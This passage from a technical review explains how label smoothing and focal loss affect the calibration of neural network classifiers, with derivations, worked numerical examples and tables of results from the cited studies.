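where yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the labelled class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. The cross-entropy between target and prediction is lowest when the two are equal. Softmax gives these probabilities when the logit of the labelled class is ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91 ≈ 4.5 above each of the others. The loss is then 0.50, and widening the gap to 10 raises it to 0.90. A hard target has no such finite optimum.

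Some papers use a different formula, which gives the labelled class 1 − α and divides α among the other K − 1 classes. In the same example, the targets become 0.90 and 0.011, and the best gap is ln 81 ≈ 4.4. The difference hardly matters with 1,000 classes, but with two classes, α = 0.1 gives the labelled class 0.95 under the first formula and 0.90 under the second. Most of the work described below uses the first formula. *probly* (2026), a software package for machine learning with uncertainty, also uses it.

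Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, rewrite the smoothed loss in terms of logits:

smoothed loss = cross-entropy + α(z_y − z̄)

Here z_y is the logit of the labelled class and z̄ is the mean of all the logits. For the logits (4, 2, 1) with class 1 correct, the added penalty at α = 0.1 is 0.1 × (4 − 2.33) = 0.167, which brings the loss to 0.34. Doubling the logits lowers the ordinary cross-entropy from 0.170 to 0.021 but raises the smoothed loss to 0.35, and tripling them raises it to 0.50. With label smoothing, training therefore can't keep lowering the loss by scaling up the logits.

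### What an exact fit would predict

Suppose that an input belongs to class k with true probability πₖ. Its label is sometimes one class and sometimes another, and the average smoothed target is (1 − α)πₖ + α/K. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the expected loss depends only on this average and is lowest when the prediction equals it:

pₖ = (1 − α)πₖ + α/K

With ten classes and α = 0.1, a network that fitted the smoothed labels exactly would output 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.01 = 0.64 for a class whose true probability is 0.70. Label smoothing is therefore not a proper scoring rule, as Horowitz and Gal (2026) point out in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*. For this reason, they keep ordinary cross-entropy in their own training method.

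A model that fits the smoothed labels exactly moves every probability towards 1/K by the same proportion, α. If α is known, subtracting α/K and dividing by 1 − α recovers the true probabilities. A single temperature cannot do this because different predictions need different temperatures. With ten classes and α = 0.1, turning 0.91 back into 1 would require T = 0, but turning 0.64 back into 0.70 would require T ≈ 0.91 if the other nine classes are equally likely.

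Label smoothing pushes predicted probabilities towards uniform, so it can improve calibration only when the network would otherwise be overconfident from overfitting. If it more than offsets that overconfidence, the network becomes underconfident.

### The first results on calibration

Müller and colleagues tested networks that were clearly overconfident. They compared label smoothing with temperature scaling on two image datasets and on English-to-German translation, where they measured the calibration of next-token predictions. The table gives the ECE, with the temperature or smoothing factor in brackets.

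| Task and network | Hard targets | Hard targets with temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 (T = 1.9) | 0.024 (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 (T = 1.4) | 0.035 (α = 0.1) |
| Translation, Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 (T = 1.13) | 0.019 (α = 0.1) |

Label smoothing removed most of the calibration error on CIFAR-100 and in translation, and half of it on ImageNet, where Müller and colleagues had not tuned α extensively. Temperature scaling did slightly better in all three cases without training a new network.

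In translation, label smoothing lowered the ECE but raised the NLL. The network trained on hard targets had a lower NLL at every temperature tested. ECE measures calibration only for the most probable token, whereas NLL also penalizes the probability that smoothing assigns to thousands of tokens that could not come next. This could add up to −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 per token to the NLL of a network that fitted the smoothed targets exactly.

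In earlier work that Müller and colleagues cite, label smoothing improved translations, raising their BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 25.3 to 25.8. Better calibration can account for only part of this gain. A translation system uses the probabilities to choose among partial sentences, so calibration can affect its output. But when Müller and colleagues calibrated the hard-target network with a higher temperature, its BLEU score rose only slightly and stayed below that of the smoothed network.

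### How much smoothing is too much

In *The Devil is in the Margin*, Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet (K = 200 classes) with several smoothing factors α. A network that fitted the smoothed targets exactly would be underconfident by α(accuracy − 1/K) on average, and its ECE would equal this gap. The table compares this prediction with their measurements, all in percent.

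| α | Accuracy | ECE predicted for an exact fit | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 | 0 | 3.73 |
| 0.05 | 65.8 | 3.3 | 3.17 |
| 0.1 | 65.0 | 6.5 | 6.53 |
| 0.2 | 65.4 | 13.0 | 12.05 |
| 0.3 | 65.6 | 19.5 | 18.04 |

From α = 0.1 upwards, the measured error is close to the prediction, which suggests that smoothing made the network underconfident by nearly the full predicted amount. The original network was only slightly overconfident (fitted temperature 1.1), so smoothing had little overconfidence to offset. ECE rose sixfold between α = 0.05 and α = 0.3, but accuracy barely changed, so a practitioner monitoring only accuracy would have missed the rise.

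The same α can be too small for one network and too large for another. Vasilev and D'yakonov found that label smoothing with α = 0.05 reduced the ECE of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 from 18.14% to 8.15%, which is still large, but raised the ECE of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 3.25% to 4.33%.

*On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) links how much label smoothing helps to overfitting. The paper's CIFAR-10 networks classified almost every training image correctly, and for one of them, VGG-16, smoothing lowered the ECE from 4.80% to 3.86%. Its ImageNet network had a training accuracy of only 77.9%, close to its test accuracy of 75.8%, and smoothing raised the ECE from 3.37% to 5.86%. But overfitting does not guarantee a benefit. Smoothing also raised the ECE of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, from 2.69% to 3.82%. The network's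 original error was small, so smoothing could easily lower its confidence too far.

Label smoothing may also help explain why some newer networks are underconfident. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) found label smoothing in the public training code of several popular image models, including ConvNeXt, whose underconfidence Hekler and colleagues had left unexplained. The paper adds that ImageNet researchers often use smoothing by default without mentioning it in their papers. Smoothing is probably not the only cause of ConvNeXt's underconfidence, because the model's training recipe includes Mixup, which also softens the targets.

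### Outputs and the last hidden layer

Label smoothing gives every incorrect class the same target probability. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target for a photograph of a cat assigns 0.01 to both "dog" and "truck", so a network that fits its training labels closely learns to give them the same logit. Temperature scaling, by contrast, keeps "dog" more probable than "truck" if the network already ranks them that way.

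This detail is lost when the network memorises individual labels instead of learning how often similar images have different ones. The exact fit described above would keep it. If the true probabilities were 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for fox, with seven other classes at zero, the exact fit would be 0.64, 0.235 and 0.055, with 0.01 for each of the rest, so dog would still be well ahead of fox. Memorising hard targets loses less of the detail, because the logits of the wrong classes can then settle at different low values.

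Müller and colleagues showed what happens in the last hidden layer, whose activations x the network turns into logits. The logit of class k is x·wₖ, where the weights wₖ act as a template for the class. The squared distance between the activations and the template is

‖x − wₖ‖² = x·x − 2x·wₖ + wₖ·wₖ.

The first term is the same for every class, and the last is usually about the same, so a higher logit for a class means the activations are closer to that class's template. If the wrong classes all have equal logits, the activations are equally far from all of their templates.

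To show this, Müller and colleagues picked three classes at a time and projected the activations onto the plane through their templates. Each class formed a broad cluster with hard targets, but with smoothing the training images formed tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle. One set of classes was toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a fish. With hard targets, the projection varied continuously between the poodles and the fish, reflecting how much a particular poodle resembled a tench, whereas with smoothing the two kinds of poodle formed an arc at a constant distance from the fish.

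In the CIFAR-100 network, clusters that were tight on training images spread towards the centre on test images, giving a full range of confidences. This explains how a network can be well calibrated on test data despite forming tight clusters on its training data.

They also estimated how much information the difference between two logits carries about which training image the network was given. Late in training with smoothing, the estimate fell to slightly above ln 2, or one bit. It would equal ln 2 if all the images of each class collapsed to a single point, so that the logits identified only the class.

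### Worse teachers

Distillation relies on information that label smoothing removes. If a large teacher network assigns a cat image a probability of 0.08 for "dog" and 0.001 for "truck", the small student network learns that the image looks more like a dog than a truck, which the label "cat" does not convey.

Müller and colleagues trained a teacher on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using hard targets and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The teacher's error rate was 0.67%, and its student's was 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error rate of 0.59%, but its student's rose to 0.91%. Because the teachers differed in both dropout and smoothing, the comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing.

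A test on CIFAR-10 is more convincing. At every temperature tested, students of teachers trained on hard targets were more accurate than students trained directly on smoothed labels. Students of teachers trained with label smoothing were no more accurate than these directly trained students, and sometimes less accurate, even though smoothing had made their teachers more accurate.

### Worse ranking by confidence

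In selective classification, a model's least confident cases are handled separately, as when a hospital passes them to a doctor. This requires wrong predictions to have lower confidence than right ones. In practice, label smoothing makes this ranking worse, although it should have no effect if the network fits the smoothed targets exactly, because (1 − α)π + α/K keeps confidences in the same order.

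Singh and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. Smoothing lowered the AUROC of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 76.0%, although its ECE and Brier score improved. The AUROC of a ResNet-50 fell from 93.8% to 73.5%. On ImageNet, where the network had overfitted little, the drop was much smaller, from 86.8% to 85.1%.

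Xia and colleagues trained image classifiers and a street-scene segmentation network from scratch, changing only the smoothing strength α between runs. In every case, more smoothing made selective classification worse, even when it improved overall accuracy. On ImageNet, keeping errors to at most 1% of accepted predictions meant rejecting almost all of the smoothed networks' predictions.

They also mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes, which the networks had not trained on, and kept the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence. The table shows the percentage of these predictions that were wrong.

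| α | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, sketches | ViT-S/16, photographs | ViT-S/16, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 17.8 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 24.1 | 2.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 27.4 | 3.3 | 20.0 |

Label smoothing with α = 0.1 nearly doubled the ResNet-50's error rate among confident predictions on photographs and nearly tripled it on sketches. It also raised the number of accepted sketches from 1,148 to 1,666. Total accepted errors rose from 168 to 470 out of 9,088 predictions.

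### Why the ranking gets worse

Xia and colleagues explain the damage by comparing the gradients of the smoothed and ordinary losses. For the logit of the predicted class, the difference between the two is

α(1 − P_error) − α/K,

where P_error is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. A positive value means that smoothing pushes the logit down. Suppose a ten-class network makes two predictions with the same confidence, one with a 10% chance of being wrong and the other with a 60% chance. At α = 0.1, the downward push is 0.08 on the safer prediction and only 0.03 on the riskier one. Smoothing thus lowers the confidence of the prediction that deserves it more.

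This imbalance does harm when the network is confident about some inputs that it has learned poorly, such as the sketches. If the network fitted every input equally well, the two predictions would not have had the same confidence, and the imbalance would be harmless. Xia and colleagues found a weaker effect in small experiments on simple tabular data, which is easier to fit.

Their measurements on test images support the explanation. Among predictions with the same confidence, the smoothed networks had higher top logits when they were wrong than when they were right. In the ResNet-50 trained on hard targets, the top logits were about the same in both cases.

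Zhou and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis from their logit formula. When the network misclassifies a training example, the labelled class has a lower logit than the predicted one, and part of the penalty α(z_y − z̄) decreases as that gap widens. They call this part error amplification. The name exaggerates its effect, because the full smoothed loss still corrects the mistake. If the logits are (4, 2, 1) and class 2 is correct, cross-entropy pushes the class 2 logit up with a gradient of magnitude 0.886, and smoothing at α = 0.1 reduces this to 0.819.

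MaxSup replaces z_y in the penalty with the largest logit, so it always lowers the logit of the predicted class. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer reached 74.21% accuracy with hard targets, 75.91% with label smoothing and 76.12% with MaxSup. Removing only the error-amplification part of label smoothing gave 75.98%, so that part had reduced accuracy only slightly. These figures do not show whether MaxSup improves calibration.

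### Repairing the ranking

A score that uses the top logit can better detect a smoothed network's errors. Xia and colleagues recommend logit normalisation, which Cattelan and Silva had proposed earlier. It subtracts the average logit from every logit, then divides the largest centred logit by the p-norm of all the centred logits, (Σ|zₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p). The user chooses the value of p from 1 to 8 that best ranks errors on held-out data.

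For example, suppose one input has logits of 6 and 3 for its top two classes, another has 9 and 6, and both have 0 for the other eight classes. Softmax gives the second input slightly more confidence, 0.95 against 0.93. With p = 2, the normalised scores are 0.84 for the first and 0.77 for the second, so the order reverses. In a smoothed network, the second input's higher top logit is a sign that its prediction may be wrong.

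The correction brought the smoothed networks close to the hard-target ones in selective classification, and the smoothed networks kept their better overall accuracy. It made little difference to networks trained on hard targets, whose top logits carry no such extra information. In one street scene, however, a large misclassified area still had high confidence after normalisation. The normalised score is not a probability, so a user who needs both a ranking and calibrated probabilities has to compute them separately.

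In 2022, Wei and colleagues proposed negative smoothing, which reverses the sign of α, for training on noisy labels. With ten classes and α = −0.1, the target is 1.09 for the labelled class and −0.01 for each of the others. No probabilities can match these targets, and the loss falls without limit as the predicted probabilities of the wrong classes approach zero. Xia and colleagues tried to reproduce the method but could not get stable training.

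### Smoothing with a margin

Ordinary smoothing penalises any gap between the labelled class and the average logit, even when the network is not overconfident. Liu and colleagues show that it approximates a linear penalty on the distances between the largest logit and all the others. The pull of such a penalty does not weaken as the distances shrink, so it always points towards a uniform prediction. Their alternative penalises only distances larger than a margin m:

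loss = cross-entropy + λ Σₖ max(0, z_max − zₖ − m)

With a margin of 6 and logits (9, 5, 0), the penalty does not apply to the second class, whose logit is only 4 below the largest. It applies to the third, whose logit is 9 below and so exceeds the margin by 3. The logits of the wrong classes can therefore differ without penalty as long as each stays within the margin of the largest logit. With ten classes and a largest logit exactly 6 above all the others, the confidence is 0.978, higher than the 0.91 that ordinary label smoothing targets at α = 0.1.

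Liu and colleagues fixed λ at 0.1 and used margins of 6 or 10. The table gives the ECE in percent.

| Data and network | Hard targets | Label smoothing | Margin-based smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 5.85 | 2.79 | 1.16 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.73 | 3.17 | 1.64 |
| Bird species, ResNet-101 | 6.75 | 5.16 | 2.78 |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 22.75 | 8.07 | 5.40 |
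| Image segmentation, ResNet-50 | 8.26 | 9.35 | 7.94 |

The margin method had the lowest ECE in every row. Its accuracy was about one point lower than that of ordinary smoothing on Tiny-ImageNet (64.7% against 65.8%) and slightly higher on the bird species and 20 Newsgroups. Liu and colleagues chose m on validation data but took α = 0.05 from earlier papers, so part of the margin method's advantage may come from tuning. With a poorly chosen margin of 20, the ECE was 3.05% on CIFAR-10 and 2.99% on Tiny-ImageNet, about the same as with ordinary smoothing.

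Label relaxation, also included in *probly*, takes a similar approach with probabilities instead of logits. It allows any prediction that gives the wrong classes a total probability of at most α, and penalises other predictions by their divergence from the nearest allowed one. With α = 0.1, the predictions (0.92, 0.08, 0) and (0.92, 0.04, 0.04) both have zero loss when the first class is correct, so the network doesn't have to treat all wrong classes alike.

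### Smoothing in both directions

A fixed α cannot suit a network that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, adjust it for each training example:

αᵢ = 2α / (1 + exp(−βgᵢcᵢ))

Here cᵢ measures how strongly the network responds to the example, using the sum of the absolute activations in the last hidden layer, in standard deviations above or below a running average. A small additional network takes the logits as input and sets gᵢ to +1 if it classifies the example as overconfident and −1 if underconfident. The constant β controls how far αᵢ can differ from α.

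With α = 0.05 and β = 4, an example with an average response gets the usual 0.05. If the response is one standard deviation above average, αᵢ rises to 0.098 when gᵢ = +1 and falls to 0.002 when gᵢ = −1. The method can reduce smoothing almost to zero, but it never makes a target sharper than a hard one. It sets gᵢ without held-out data, so it doesn't directly check whether the examples it treats as overconfident really are.

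Bahavan and colleagues added the adjustment to both ordinary and margin-based smoothing. The table gives the ECE in percent, averaged over three training runs for the smoothing methods. The last column shows results for a network trained on hard targets and corrected with temperature scaling.

| Data and network | Ordinary | Ordinary, adjusted | Margin | Margin, adjusted | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
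| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.56 | 1.77 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 2.04 | 2.56 | 1.81 | 1.55 | 2.08 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 3.59 | 1.29 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 3.68 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 3.07 | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.27 | 3.62 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 5.42 | 4.29 | 5.00 | 4.42 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 6.08 | 7.48 | 6.10 | 4.51 | 3.06 |

The adjustment improved margin-based smoothing in all six cases, though mostly by small amounts. It improved ordinary smoothing in four cases and made it worse in the other two, which were the ResNet-101 networks outside CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling alone had a lower ECE than any of the smoothing methods.

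The CIFAR-10 results also depend on the choice of bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins holding equal numbers of predictions give less biased estimates. With such bins, the ResNet-50's calibration error rises from 1.21% to 3.34% for margin-based smoothing and from 1.12% to 3.20% for its adjusted version. Ordinary smoothing with the adjustment then has the lowest error of the five, at 2.30%.

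Bahavan and colleagues also tested the methods on classifying aircraft models and bird species, with one training run per method. For a vision transformer on the aircraft data, the adjustment lowered the ECE of ordinary smoothing from 20.53% to 12.38% but raised that of margin-based smoothing from 21.89% to 23.99%. They recommend the adjusted margin method for standard image datasets and adjusted ordinary smoothing for datasets with similar classes, such as these. The second recommendation is based on four comparisons between ordinary smoothing and its adjusted version, and the adjusted version did better in three.

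## Focal loss

Label smoothing changes the training target. Focal loss keeps the hard target and changes how much each example counts, so that an example contributes less the better the network already classifies it. If p is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class, then

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ log p.

The focusing parameter γ sets how strongly the factor (1 − p)^γ reduces the loss, and γ = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. For the logits (4, 2, 1) with class 1 correct, the predicted probability p of class 1 is 0.844 and the cross-entropy is 0.170. With γ = 3, the factor is 0.0038, so the focal loss is 0.0006.

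### Origin in object detection

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced the loss to train object detectors, not to improve calibration. A single-pass detector scores about 100,000 candidate locations in each image, and nearly all of them contain only background. Each easy background location adds little to the loss, but there can be a thousand of them for every object, so together they can outweigh the objects.

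Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 at each of 1,000 background locations and 0.1 at one object. With cross-entropy, the background contributes 10.1 to the total loss and the object 2.3, so training mostly improves predictions that are already correct. With focal loss at γ = 2, the background contributes 0.001 and the object 1.9.

Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best. Their detector, RetinaNet, was more accurate than the best two-stage detectors of the time, which first narrow the candidate locations down to one or two thousand. They also note that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which discounts the examples with the largest errors. A mislabelled image therefore counts as a hard example and keeps nearly its full weight.

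### The gradient factor

Training follows the gradient of the loss, so that is where any effect on calibration must come from. The derivative of the focal loss with respect to p is

−(1/p) · [(1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p].

The derivative of cross-entropy is −1/p, so the expression in square brackets is the factor by which focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient:

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

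The second term appears because raising p also lowers the example's weight. Both losses depend on the logits only through p, so by the chain rule, their gradients for a given example differ by the same factor for every logit and every network parameter.

| p | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.38 |
| 0.2 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
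| 0.9 | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.004 | 0.00006 |

Focal loss produces slightly larger gradients than cross-entropy on examples that the network gets badly wrong, and much smaller gradients on examples it gets right with confidence. The two losses have equal gradients when p, the predicted probability of the correct class, is about 0.37 for γ = 1 and about 0.25 for γ = 3.

Focal loss limits the growth of the logits because its gradient shrinks faster than that of cross-entropy as the logits grow. Suppose the logits are (4, 2, 1) and the first class is correct, with predicted probability p. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the correct logit has magnitude 1 − p = 0.156. If the logits double, it falls to 0.020, about an eighth as large. With focal loss at γ = 3, the magnitude falls from 0.0022 to 0.0000007, a drop by a factor of more than 3,000.

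Unlike the label-smoothed loss, focal loss has no minimum at finite logits, so it slows their growth but doesn't limit it. Most training recipes also include weight decay, which can balance the small gradient of focal loss at a much lower confidence than it could balance the gradient of cross-entropy.

### What happens during training

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, studied how overconfidence develops and proposed focal loss as a remedy. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy for 350 epochs and tracked the NLL of correct and incorrect test predictions separately. The average test NLL rose after they cut the learning rate at epoch 150, much as it had in Guo and colleagues' 2017 experiment. The whole rise came from misclassified images, while the NLL of correctly classified images kept falling.

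Entropy fell for both misclassified and correctly classified images, so the network was becoming more confident even in its mistakes. By epoch 300 it classified every training image correctly, but further training kept moving images into the highest confidence bin.

They then trained the same network with focal loss at γ = 1, 2 and 3. The NLL of misclassified test images rose much less, and the average test NLL stayed low. The focal networks were also less confident when they were right. The norm of the last layer's weights followed the pattern expected from g. It was larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy early in training, when p is low for many examples, and the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250. Calibration was best with γ = 3, followed by γ = 2 and then γ = 1.

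Mukhoti and colleagues compared focal loss with stopping cross-entropy training early, at the epoch with the best validation ECE, NLL or accuracy. Focal loss had lower test error and lower ECE under all three criteria. Stopping at the best validation ECE improved the cross-entropy network's calibration but made its test error much higher.

They also compared cross-entropy and focal loss without weight decay or batch normalisation, by training a logistic regression with two weights on 4,000 points from a dataset in which they had flipped 10% of the labels. Both losses led to the same decision boundary, but the model trained with cross-entropy had much larger weights and gave almost all of its mistakes a confidence above 90%. This shows the effect on the weights clearly, but it is weaker evidence about calibration. If the test set contains flipped labels too, a perfectly calibrated model would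 also give about 90% confidence to most of the points it gets wrong.

### The entropy bound

Mukhoti and colleagues also offer a more formal argument. For γ ≥ 1, Bernoulli's inequality gives (1 − p)^γ ≥ 1 − γp. Multiplying both sides by −log p, which is never negative, gives

focal loss ≥ −log p − γ(−p log p).

With a hard target, −log p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the prediction. The quantity −p log p is one term of the prediction's entropy H, so it cannot exceed H. Therefore

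focal loss ≥ divergence from the target − γH.

They conclude that minimising focal loss keeps the prediction close to the target while favouring a higher entropy, with γ setting the balance.

The bound makes this plausible but does not prove it, because its two sides can be far apart. For the logits (4, 2, 1) and γ = 3, the focal loss is 0.0006 and the right-hand side is about −1.40, so lowering the focal loss to zero puts no useful constraint on the right-hand side. With a hard target, focal loss depends only on the probability of the labelled class, so it cannot directly reward spreading the remaining probability over more classes. The gradient factor is an exact result and explains more than the bound does.

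### Choosing gamma for each example

A larger γ does not always help. At γ = 7, the gradient factor is already down to 0.05 at p = 0.5, so the gradient is much smaller than under cross-entropy while the prediction is still uncertain. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore let γ depend on the current probability of the labelled class. They derive a formula for the γ that makes the factor cross 1 at a chosen p. They choose p near 0.25, so that harder examples get larger gradients than under cross-entropy and easier ones get smaller gradients.

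The schedule that later papers call FLSD-53 uses γ = 5 when p, the predicted probability of the correct class, is below 0.2, and γ = 3 otherwise. The larger value strengthens the gradient on the hardest examples. At p = 0.05, the ratio g of the focal loss gradient to the cross-entropy gradient is 1.38 for γ = 5 and 1.26 for γ = 3. The schedule performed well across the image and text datasets it was tested on, but the two values remain a rule of thumb. We can use g to calculate where the gradient should weaken, but not how overconfident a particular network would otherwise become.

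### Why the best prediction is not the true probability

Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose that of 100 identical inputs, 91 belong to class A and 9 to class B, and the network gives A a probability of 0.70. With γ = 2, each A example pulls the logit of A up by 0.30 × g(0.70) = 0.072, and each B example pulls it down by 0.70 × g(0.30) = 0.70. The totals, 6.5 up and 6.3 down, nearly cancel, so training would settle close to 0.70, although the true frequency is 0.91. This happens because the factor g reduces the pull of the A examples, which the network already classifies correctly, much more than that of the B examples.

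*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that the prediction with the lowest expected focal loss ranks the classes in the right order, so a network that reached it would choose the most probable class. A loss with this property is called "classification-calibrated", but the term concerns only the choice of class. For any γ above zero, the probabilities in that prediction are generally wrong.

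They also show how to undo the distortion. If q is the prediction that minimises the expected focal loss, the true probabilities are

πₖ = h(qₖ) / Σⱼ h(qⱼ), where h(q) = q / g(q, γ).

This g is the same as before, and dividing by it restores the weight that focal loss removed from well-classified examples. The formula has no parameters to fit, since γ is known from training, and it never changes the predicted class. The table gives the true probability that corresponds to a two-class output.

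| Output | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.9997 |

With two classes, the ideal focal model is underconfident unless the classes are equally likely or one of them is certain. With more classes, it is underconfident whenever its top output is above 0.5, but it can be overconfident when the top output is very low. For example, if one of 1,000 classes has an output of 0.10 and the others share the rest equally, the true probability of the first class at γ = 1 is 0.090. Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe that the entropy argument does not reveal such cases. This overconfidence is small, however, and mostly requires many classes and a small γ.

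A single temperature cannot always replace the formula. At γ = 2, the formula converts the output (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to true probabilities of about (0.64, 0.23, 0.13). It raises the ratio between the first two classes to the power 2.0 but the ratio between the last two only to the power 1.4, whereas a temperature would use the same power for both. Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three classes and known probabilities. Temperature scaling brought the outputs of focal-trained networks closer to the true probabilities but left a large error, while the formula removed nearly all of the error.

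### When the underconfidence helps

Mukhoti and colleagues recommend focal loss for calibration, while Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that it gives wrong probabilities even in the ideal case. Both can be right because real networks rarely reach the ideal case. Overfitting makes them overconfident on new inputs, and at some value of γ the underconfidence caused by focal loss roughly cancels this out.

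If so, the best γ should be larger when the network overfits more, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10. The γ with the lowest ECE was 0 for a ResNet with 8 layers, 1 with 20 layers and 2 with 110 layers. When they trained the 110-layer network on a tenth of the images, the best γ rose to 3.

The recovery formula provides a second test. Applying it should improve calibration if the network is close to the ideal focal solution and harm it if overfitting has already cancelled the underconfidence. The formula greatly lowered the 110-layer network's ECE on SVHN, a larger set of photographed house numbers, but raised it on CIFAR-10. In further experiments on 30 datasets, cross-entropy was better calibrated than focal loss on most, and the formula brought focal loss to about the same level as cross-entropy.

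Focal loss and label smoothing both lower confidence. As expected, when the two were combined with a smoothing factor of 0.1, the ECE of the 110-layer network grew as γ increased.

The clearest evidence that focal loss can harm calibration comes from ImageNet, where networks tend to overfit less. Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022), in *AdaFocal*, trained three networks there with cross-entropy and with the per-example focal loss schedule of Mukhoti and colleagues. The table gives the ECE in percent, computed with equal-count bins, and includes one network on CIFAR-100 for contrast.

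| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Focal loss with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 5.64 | 2.97 (T = 1.17) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.93 | 16.77 | 2.62 (T = 0.74) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-110 | 1.28 | 18.66 | 2.51 (T = 0.70) |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 1.82 | 19.19 | 2.24 (T = 0.70) |

On CIFAR-100, focal loss removed two thirds of the calibration error and left the network slightly overconfident. On ImageNet, the same schedule greatly increased calibration errors that had been small. It made the networks underconfident, with fitted temperatures well below 1, and temperature scaling reversed most of the increase. Training with focal loss on a large dataset without post-hoc correction may therefore give much worse probabilities than ordinary training.

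### A proper loss with a correction left out

Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, express the same idea in a form that makes the compensation easier to estimate. They prove that focal loss splits exactly into a fixed map that raises the confidence of the softmax output and a proper loss applied to the result. The map is the recovery formula of Charoenphakdee and colleagues.

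Training with focal loss is therefore the same as adding this map as a final layer and training the whole model with a proper loss, which pushes the map's output towards the frequencies in the training data. At test time, however, the user reads the softmax output, before the map is applied, and this is less confident than the map's output. For example, if 80 of 100 identical training inputs are positive, the map's output approaches 0.80, but at γ = 2 the softmax output is about 0.63.

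With two classes, the map is nearly identical to temperature scaling with 1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85. For γ = 2 this gives T ≈ 0.36, and both methods turn an output of 0.70 into 0.91. With three classes, the closest match is temperature scaling with 1/T ≈ 0.64γ + 0.91, but its results can differ from the map's by up to eight percentage points when γ is large.

Komisarenko and Kull use this link to explain why networks trained with focal loss often need no further correction. Networks trained with cross-entropy commonly need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 on new data. If overfitting has the same effect under focal loss, and leaving out the map is like leaving out a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5, the temperature still needed is the product of the two, about 1.

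The estimate is rough, partly because Komisarenko and Kull matched the map to temperatures only for two to four classes. With ten classes, an output of 0.7 for one and the rest spread evenly, the map at γ = 3 acts on the top class like a temperature of about 0.54. Their CIFAR-10 networks needed a temperature of 1.59 after cross-entropy training, and multiplying the two gives an estimate of 0.86 for focal loss. The measured temperature at γ = 3 was 0.75, which is also below 1 and roughly the size predicted.

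The next table gives their fitted temperatures for a ResNet-50, chosen by validation NLL and averaged over five training runs.

| γ in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 1.59 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

On all three datasets, the networks go from overconfident to underconfident as γ rises, and the change happens between γ = 1 and γ = 3. A high γ can also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.0% with cross-entropy to 93.1% at γ = 7, although on Tiny-ImageNet it rose by one point.

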